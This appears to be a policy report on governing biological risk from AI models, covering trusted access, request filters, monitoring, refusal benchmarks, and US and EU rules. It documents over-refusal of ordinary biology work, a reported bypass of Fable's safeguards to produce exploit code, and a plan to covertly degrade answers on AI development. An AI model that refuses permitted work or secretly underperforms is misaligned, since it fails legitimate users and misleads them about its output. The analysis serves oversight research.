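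Colleagues may know things that an AI company cannot see, such as that a scientist has no reason to study a particular toxin or has started working alone at odd hours. OpenAI tries to make use of this knowledge by requiring institutions to have reporting channels and a named lead. How well this works depends on how seriously the institution takes the requirements. A good lead would know the approved projects and regularly compare them with what people are doing, but an institution could also give the title to a manager who never checks.

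Stolen accounts are a different problem, because the approved user may be entirely trustworthy. The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each account has an independent chance p of being compromised in a year, the chance that an organisation with n accounts suffers at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each user's account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. A laboratory with five users then has about a 0.5% chance of at least one compromise, while a company with 500 users has about a 39% chance. If better security cut the company's risk per account to 0.01%, its overall chance would still be nearly 5%. These numbers are invented, and real accounts are not independent, because one successful attack can expose many at once. But the example shows why a large, respectable customer is not automatically a safe one. Limiting access to the staff who need it, as OpenAI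 requires for GPT-Rosalind, reduces the number of accounts that could be compromised.

The 24-hour reporting rule helps only after someone notices a theft. Until then, the best protection is to limit what each account can do. An account approved for one project should not give access to all of the model's biological functions, and a developer can close the account when the project ends.

Some applicants will lie. Under OpenAI's terms, a false statement on the form is a serious breach of contract, which gives the company grounds to act against the customer. This should discourage a drug company from exaggerating its controls, because it has money and a reputation to lose. It will have much less effect on someone planning an attack, who has already accepted far greater risks than a lawsuit. Declarations are therefore most useful for making honest organisations think about their controls and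 for settling who is responsible afterwards. To check whether a statement is true, the developer needs evidence from a source the applicant doesn't control.

Honest declarations also go out of date as staff leave and projects change direction. OpenAI requires customers to report such changes, and fixed renewal dates let the developer ask about them. A programme would benefit from both, because a laboratory may forget to report a change but will probably answer an email warning that its access is about to expire.

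### Who is left out

Carter and Butchello warn that the usual measures of legitimacy favour well-known, well-funded institutions over new and poorly funded ones, especially those in the Global South. A biologist at a new institute in a poor country may lack the official email address, long list of publications and office for handling grant documents that an equally capable biologist at a famous university has.

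Some of the companies' requirements are also hard for small organisations to meet. A laboratory of four people would struggle to divide sensitive duties among several employees or run a convincing anonymous reporting system, since everybody would guess who had complained. It might still be quite safe, because people who share a room know a lot about each other's work. A developer that wants the same level of security from everyone will sometimes have to accept different evidence from small laboratories.

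Independent researchers have an even harder time. OpenAI's programmes approve organisations, so a scientist between jobs or working alone has no obvious way to get access. The reasons are partly about security, since an organisation can supervise its staff and gives the developer someone to contact about suspicious activity on an account. But a university or professional body could meet the same need by agreeing to sponsor and supervise an independent scientist's work.

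A researcher's location can matter more than their qualifications in deciding which models they can use. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 Claude subscriptions, either free or at $15 a month, to scientists around the world. To qualify, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution filled in a verification form, and could then add the laboratory's researchers. Any researcher could also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project. A professor running a laboratory in Nairobi could have qualified for a subscription, but when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the following month, only US organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

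Laboratories excluded from a specialised model lose little in some cases. OpenAI's updated GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 by about one to seven percentage points on three of the company's own tests, so a laboratory that could use GPT-5.5 without constant refusals would not be far behind. A laboratory that also lacked trusted access to the general-purpose models would lose much more, because it would face the standard safeguards, which OpenAI says can get in researchers' way.

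Vetting will turn away many more honest people than dangerous ones because far more honest people apply. If 5,000 people apply, one of them malicious, and the process wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it will reject about 250 honest scientists and at most one attacker. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous, and the developer should explain it where possible and let the applicant appeal. An unexplained refusal could also do the applicant lasting damage if other companies or funders came to treat it as a warning.

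The people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one argued for a human reviewer who could consider unusual circumstances instead of relying on automated checks. The framework already lets applicants give a reasonable explanation when the normal evidence is missing. Applicants could lie in these explanations, so flexibility is safest when reviewers accept a different kind of evidence, such as a reference from an established collaborator, rather than simply less evidence.

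Existing scientific communities could do some of the vetting. Carter and Butchello suggest that a funder or research network could run a platform for its own members, whose work it already knows. A vaccine funder supporting a laboratory in Senegal would know far more about it than a reviewer in San Francisco could learn from its website. This would help laboratories that already have a good funder or collaborators, but newcomers would need another way to apply. Otherwise, the networks would reproduce the existing bias.

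Careful vetting costs money, which companies can recover by charging more for a model. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project stressed that legitimate users should have free or low-cost access. If vetting costs push up the price, a programme could approve poorer laboratories that then can't afford the model.

Excluding scientists from a hosted programme can weaken security as well as slow research. A scientist who cannot get in may download an open biological tool instead, and no AI company will see how that tool is used. This is a reason to give plausible applicants limited access, for example for low-risk tasks, while the developer checks them further. It does not justify approving everyone, because a hosted model may offer abilities that the open tools lack.

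### Assessing the risk of trusted access itself

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that biological risk evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment, with less consistent attention to trusted access programmes and other settings that could significantly change a model's risk. Evaluating the biological risks of trusted access is one of the report's five priorities for developers, who must assess such risks under European law.

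Companies do sometimes test the abilities they give to approved users. Anthropic's experts, for example, tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. But testing a model cannot establish how likely the wrong person is to get access to it. That depends on the quality of the vetting, the number of accounts, the customers' own security and who applies. People who want dangerous help have a particular reason to seek a model with fewer restrictions, so the share of malicious people could be higher among applicants than among ordinary users.

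A risk assessment of a model's public version can be misleading when applied to the trusted-access version. A developer might reasonably argue that the public version's filters would stop most harmful requests. But it has deliberately relaxed some of those filters for approved users, so the argument for the trusted-access version has to rely much more on vetting, supervision and the ability to close an account quickly.

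Developers could test these protections by hiring outsiders to submit realistic false applications and measuring how many get through. They could also audit a random sample of customers to check whether the named lead exists and knows which projects the company approved. They could also run a drill in which a customer reports a stolen account, and time how long it takes to shut off access.

OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for applications, refusals, suspensions or incidents in the announcements and terms that set up their programmes. Publishing totals would reveal little to an attacker. Breaking them down by country and type of institution would show whether small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries were getting access.

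## Filtering requests and monitoring use

A developer can vet the people who get a less restricted model, but it will never vet most of the public. If it also wants to offer the model to the public, it has to control what the model does for those users. It can filter requests as they arrive and keep records of use to look for misuse that the filter missed, but both measures depend on hosted access.

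### One model at two levels

A developer can release one model at two levels of access. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards, and Anthropic lifts some of them for Mythos customers, depending on their access programme.

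This arrangement is more flexible than leaving hazardous data out of training. The developer trains one model instead of two, can adjust the filter within weeks, and can give one customer access to one subject. But the hazardous ability remains in the model that the public uses, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the filter recognising which requests to block.

On subjects where the filter intervened, Fable 5 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an older model already available to the public. So if the filter works, releasing Fable 5 gives malicious users little additional direct help with biology. It may still help them indirectly, because Fable 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at programming, which is useful for running biological software.

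The protection also depends on how much weaker the substitute model is. By August, biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5, which had done almost as well as Mythos 5 on SecureBio's virology test. For questions like those on the test, switching models seems to withhold very little knowledge. The gap may well be wider on long research projects, and Opus 5 has its own safeguards against weapons-related requests.

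### What happens to a flagged request

A safety classifier checks each request before Fable answers. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker Claude model answered them automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 5 as the current version's fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for computer security. Companies that build their own software on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that they can choose a refusal instead.

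Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less harmful. A student whose question about cell division triggers the filter still gets a good answer from Opus. A scientist halfway through a long analysis may be affected more, because the weaker model takes over part of the work.

A classifier has to be fast and use little compute because it runs on every request, which limits how carefully it can judge each one. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the two-stage check Anthropic uses for computer security requests to Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. The check also covers files, search results and connected tools, which matters for agents because much of what they read doesn't come from the user. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and chemistry,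 so questions on those subjects don't trigger a fallback to another model.

Anthropic promised at Fable's launch to tell users about every fallback. But for requests about building advanced AI models, it initially planned to make Fable less effective without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic agreed to make these limits visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

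*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, a pharmaphorum article, discusses the invisible downgrades together with the biology filter, which could lead readers to think that Anthropic had secretly weakened answers about biology. The downgrade policy Willison describes covered only AI development.

Scientists have to report which model produced a result, so they need to know when a request has fallen back to another model. The switch can be easy to miss even when it is visible. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log instead of in the answer, so people testing Fable had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had done.

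### The June launch and the August update

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it worried that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks, such as predicting how changes to a gene-therapy virus affect its shell. A well-resourced group's requests might look much like a drug company's, so a filter that catches only obvious weapons questions could miss them.

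Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. The broad filter let programmers and accountants use the model sooner, but biologists mostly had to wait.

In early data, Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average includes sessions unrelated to the subjects being filtered. If, hypothetically, 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted all of them, the overall rate would be only 3%, even though biologists could never use the model for biology without interruption.

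Users soon complained that Claude Fable 5 refused basic questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke and quotes one person's quip that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the restrictions on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

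On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now help far more often with interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and give doctors more support with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and requests on those subjects went to Opus 5.

Anthropic illustrated the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests lie towards the harmful end. Next to them is a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but are blocked in case they are not. At launch, the filter blocked nearly everything in this margin. The update moved the blocking boundary towards the harmful end, so many of these requests now get through.

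Loosening a filter to let more harmless requests through will usually let more harmful ones through as well. A developer can reduce this trade-off by making the filter better at telling the two apart. Anthropic says it both moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests and improved its classifier's ability to distinguish them. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for which content to allow, and described harmless uses in much more detail. After getting comments from experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier.

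Anthropic then checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement doesn't give the share of such requests that the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can see that Fable became more useful but can't tell whether it also became less safe.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

As with vetting, even an accurate filter will mostly block honest people if harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. One filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A second catches just as many but wrongly flags only 0.15%.

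| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | About 1% | About 6% |

The second filter is far better for users, but about 15 of every 16 requests it blocks are still harmless. If a developer closed accounts after a single flag, most of the users who lost access would be innocent.

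A two-stage check could bring the first filter's performance close to the second's. If the second stage cleared 85% of the false alarms and kept 99% of the true alarms, about 1,500 false blocks and 98 correct ones would remain. The second stage would process only about 10,100 of the million requests, so the developer could use a larger and slower model for it.

Small error rates also add up over a long session. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of triggering the filter, independently of the others, a session with 30 requests has about a 26% chance of at least one interruption. If the error rate is 0.15%, the chance is about 4%. In practice, errors tend to cluster by subject, so a microbiologist might be interrupted far more often than a historian.

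In the example, the false-positive rate falls by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic's 85% is a different quantity, which the company has described in two ways. In August, it reported a fall in the number of biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct ones. In September, it said the same update made the filter fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither figure gives the share of harmless requests that the filter blocked before or after the change. A fall in fallbacks also doesn't show that a filter has improved, since switching the filter off would eliminate them.

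The count of false positives also depends on what the developer regards as a mistake. When Fable sends a vaccine researcher's virology question to Opus 5, the filter has followed Anthropic's rules, because virology is a restricted subject, but from the researcher's point of view it has blocked a harmless request. Training the classifier better cannot fix this kind of false positive if a dangerous version of the question would use the same words. The developer needs to know who is asking, which is a good reason to combine a public filter with trusted access.

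### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Nuclear science has a similar problem, since the physics behind power reactors also applies to weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, had built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had been working together for over a year.

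NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a secrecy level that allowed sharing with the company, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

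The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because the test probably included few harmless prompts. The three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were worrying, which would leave about 81 harmless prompts out of 300, if that was the total. By the statistical rule of three, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 3.7% of such prompts. Real users also ask about nuclear matters in ways that test writers don't anticipate.

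When Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another Anthropic system, which summarised flagged conversations in groups, used the extra context to correctly identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

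Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as monitoring traffic, whereas Fable's biology filter switches models before the user gets an answer. False alarms do less damage in monitoring because the developer can check them before acting, but a harmful answer may already have reached the user. For a subject that comes up as rarely as nuclear weapons, a developer could reasonably use both approaches. This would be harder in biology, where worrying requests overlap with the everyday work of a large industry.

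### Monitoring across sessions

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A developer can learn very little from one question about growing cells, but a month of questions from the same account may reveal a harmful project. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, on every platform that offers the models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out this requirement, which took effect with Fable's launch on 9 June.

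The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic had not stored their conversations. Anthropic promises not to use the stored data for training or for anything unrelated to safety. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The exception for flagged data is important in science because a project can easily last longer than a month.

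Monitoring is especially important for approved life scientists, because their version of Mythos allows much of what Fable's filter would stop. A virology laboratory will ask about viruses, so the subject alone is a poor warning sign. A change in behaviour would be more informative, such as a cancer group suddenly asking about toxins. To notice such a change, the developer would have to compare an account's recent use with its history and its approved project. In its retention policy, Anthropic explains why patterns matter but doesn't mention comparing use with approved projects.

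Many regulated companies disliked the retention rule. Some must by law restrict who sees confidential documents or drug safety reports. On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

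OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to the technology news site The Stack. The approach suits hospitals and drug companies with private data, and it gives the first review to people who know the work.

But the customer has to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security teams at regulated firms will now have to staff the queue. A large bank already has people for this. In a laboratory of six, the person who reads the alerts may be a close colleague of the person who caused them, or the same person. A developer could require small customers to name an outside reviewer, or require that the most serious alerts also go to the developer. Anthropic's announcement does not describe an exception of this kind.

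The new system was due to roll out in phases from the autumn. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. Their requests still go through Fable's classifiers, but Anthropic says that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not sufficient, so it has temporarily accepted weaker monitoring than it considers necessary. The weaker monitoring matters more for computer security customers with a similar exemption for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, because that model has looser filters.

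### Comparing how models refuse

Company figures are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own rules and measurements. BioTIER, a test from SecureBio, puts the same 542 prompts to every model. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) used them to test 52 models from ten developers.

| Set of prompts | Number | Who should get an answer |
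|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | No ordinary users or scientists, with narrow exceptions for testing safeguards |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists only |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the dangerous ones | 144 | Everyone |

The public version of a model should refuse the first two sets of prompts and answer the third. SecureBio gave each prompt to each model ten times. Three other AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. They agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged.

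The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 hazardous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it also answered the smallest share of the 144 harmless prompts, 76.3%. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, though many of them did so because they rarely refused prompts of any kind.

SecureBio deliberately included many harmless questions about subjects such as virology and biological weapons in this test, and most of Sonnet 4.6's mistaken refusals were on topics close to the boundary. Its 24% refusal rate therefore does not measure how often it refuses ordinary biology questions. The mix of prompts is also very different from real use. Nearly three quarters of BioTIER's prompts should be refused, compared with one in 10,000 in the invented example above, so its scores cannot be used to estimate how many honest people a filter blocks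 in a day.

The scores also changed quickly. When SecureBio tested four leading models again on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change on harmless ones. Nearly all of its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, which had produced none in the earlier test. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. Gemini's result is good evidence that a developer can block more hazardous requests without blocking many more harmless ones. The falls for GPT-5.5 and Grok show that a hosted model's safeguards can weaken after release without a change in the model's name, so testing only before release is not enough.

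SecureBio also found that most models answered every hazardous prompt on one subject, which it did not name. Even the four strictest models made over 40% of their mistakes on that subject. Such a gap would be hard to see in an average score, and SecureBio can tell developers about it privately.

BioTIER measures whether a model refuses requests, not how dangerous its answers are. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful, so a wrong answer to a hazardous question counts as a failure just as a correct one does. They also tested only single requests in a conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another developer's results on the test, stresses that BioTIER assumes a particular policy for general users. If Mythos's access programme works as intended, Mythos should do "worse" than Fable on the dual-use set, because approved scientists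 are supposed to get those answers.

The published results include Claude models up to Opus 4.8 but not Fable. At launch, Fable sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 would probably have written many of Fable's answers to these prompts anyway.

OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts, the highest rate of any open-weight model tested. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in ability, and concludes that even the strictest filter offers little practical security if a capable, permissive model is freely available. This is a serious objection to relying on filters, but it applies less to abilities that only the newest hosted models have, because a filter can still delay access to them by some months.

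Open models also give scientists an alternative when a filter blocks their work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, September 2026) compared two Claude models with four leading open-weight models, at a total cost of $4.59. Constantinides and Quick asked the models about a soap-like substance that laboratories use to remove human cells from patients' samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and all four open models answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 85% each, and Opus 5 scored 75%.

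The comparison is too small to rank the models. It used one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. DeepSeek scored 60% at one setting and 85% at another, so the ten-point gap between Opus 5 and the best open models could easily be chance. Constantinides and Quick themselves call it a "single example". They also say that Claude's filters have been erratic, once blocking an explanation of a basic term in genome analysis in the same week that Opus freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

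Even one refusal shows that the filter on Opus 5.5 could block a reasonable question about medical diagnosis. The refusal notice said that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. If Anthropic keeps tightening the filters on each new Opus model, biologists without trusted access will have to choose between an older Claude model and an open one.

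## Outside rules and changes to access after release

A developer decides who can use its model, but a government can overrule that decision. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 three days after their launch. The dispute was about computer security, but officials could try to use the same power against a scientific model.

### The export controls on Claude Mythos 5

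Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

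The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

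The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the administration did not publicly explain how it was choosing them. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

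The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to all foreign nationals. The other (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never before used its power over emerging technology.

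It is unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on a hosted model's answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not count potential access to a technology as its release. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

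On this reading, export law is poorly suited to staged release. Giving foreigners the weights of a private model probably counts as releasing technology. However, the rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, so they might not cover an open-weight biological model at all. The law would then restrict a developer that shares weights with a few foreign laboratories more than one that publishes them for everyone.

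The order also selected users by nationality, which is a poor guide to risk. It would have cut off a foreign virologist at an American vaccine laboratory while allowing access to an American with no scientific reason to use the model.

In return for the removal of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The department could impose the controls again, and Spencer Fane points out that its letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not needed an interagency review. The department could therefore restrict a biological model without formally consulting agencies that know more about biology. Anthropic agrees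 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order that directed agencies to create a voluntary framework for AI models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a leading model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

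The June episode made this less voluntary in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and the company did so (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework emerged from a White House meeting with AI companies in August, but the administration kept it private. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition's letter asking the president to release the framework. Secrecy may be justified for a test that would reveal dangerous information, but it is much harder to justify for the rules on who gets a model first, because a small company cannot prepare for rules it has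 not seen.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that each would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

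Companies face no penalty for missing these dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that when the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to make it binding. It was still voluntary as of early December.

Outside auditors could be very useful for checking how well trusted access programmes vet and supervise their customers. But a company can meet the December deadline simply by hiring an auditor. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor can inspect and publish.

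Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program started in cooperation with the US government, but the company's current invitation to life scientists does not mention officials. It is unclear from Anthropic's public descriptions whether officials advise on the criteria, choose participants or can veto an applicant. This matters to a foreign scientist who wants to appeal against a refusal, because Anthropic may not have made the decision alone. No public rule appears to require the government's involvement, but after the events of June the company has a strong reason to seek it.

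### Bills before Congress

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists dozens of recent US bills on biosecurity and AI. The table shows the six most directly relevant to staged release or the controls around it. In a markup, a committee debates and amends a bill before deciding whether to send it to the full chamber.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in August 2026 |
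|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Have the Energy Department evaluate the most advanced models before deployment, including their potential to help with weapons | No markup |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Require disclosures about certain large models' training data, abilities, tests and known risks | No markup |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers | No markup |
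| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Have the government's standards institute develop technical standards for DNA screening | Markup, but no floor vote |
| Cloud LAB Act | Support remotely operated laboratories, with identity checks and records of experiments | No markup |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Create a secure government portal for biological datasets | No markup |

None of these proposals had become law by August. The first two focus on large AI models, while the others deal with DNA, laboratories and data. None is aimed at a university that wants to publish a small protein model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions another proposal, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that two House members put forward in June.

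Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to go further on biological models. Their recommendations, which are not part of a pending bill, include binding national standards for rating these tools and controlling access, and a federal platform to host them. They would also require developers of the most advanced biological design tools to document a risk assessment before releasing the weights.

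A victim can already sue a model's developer under ordinary state law, but would have to prove that the model's output caused the injury. That would be very hard if an attacker had also used textbooks, other software and months of laboratory work. A compensation claim also comes too late to prevent an epidemic. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore treat liability as a backstop to safety rules and access controls.

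### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term for risks from the most advanced models, to assess and reduce biological risks. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security measures and incident reporting. Companies that sign the Code can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that they meet them in another way.

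GovAI finds that these rules leave companies a lot of discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the EU's AI Office. Companies use different methods and baselines, so regulators struggle to compare their results. Regulators also see little of how a company responds when a worrying finding emerges. GovAI's October 2026 report makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities for companies:

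- assess the biological risks of trusted access
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- report how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report uplift in a standard format

Linking thresholds to responses would probably help staged release the most. If Anthropic had to state in advance which access restrictions would follow from a CB-2 rating, regulators could check whether it had applied them. A standard format for reporting uplift would be more useful for comparing companies, since uplift measured against the internet alone is different from uplift measured against last year's models. GovAI's recommendations are not law, and some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

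The AI Office is also paying for better tests. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium that includes GovAI and is led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

### The gap around small biological models

Most of these duties and promises apply to companies with large general-purpose models. Europe's rules may not cover even a large biological model. The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model partly by whether its training used more than 10²³ operations, but they focus on models that generate language, images or other media. Evo 2's training far exceeded that figure, but it generates DNA. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that this contradicts the Act's own concern with biology, since the criteria for systemic risk include whether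 a model works with biological sequences.

GPT-Rosalind, as a language model, fits the European definition much more easily. A small protein model from a university or start-up is mostly subject to voluntary norms, such as the NTI framework, and to its funder's conditions. US law restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, but nothing comparable covers the output of a biological model.

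The main argument for extending duties to small models is that a cheap model trained on data about dangerous viruses may be more hazardous than a very large one. Checking such a model before release is especially important if its makers plan to publish the weights. Binding rules would also help careful scientists, who now risk losing users and recognition to less careful competitors.

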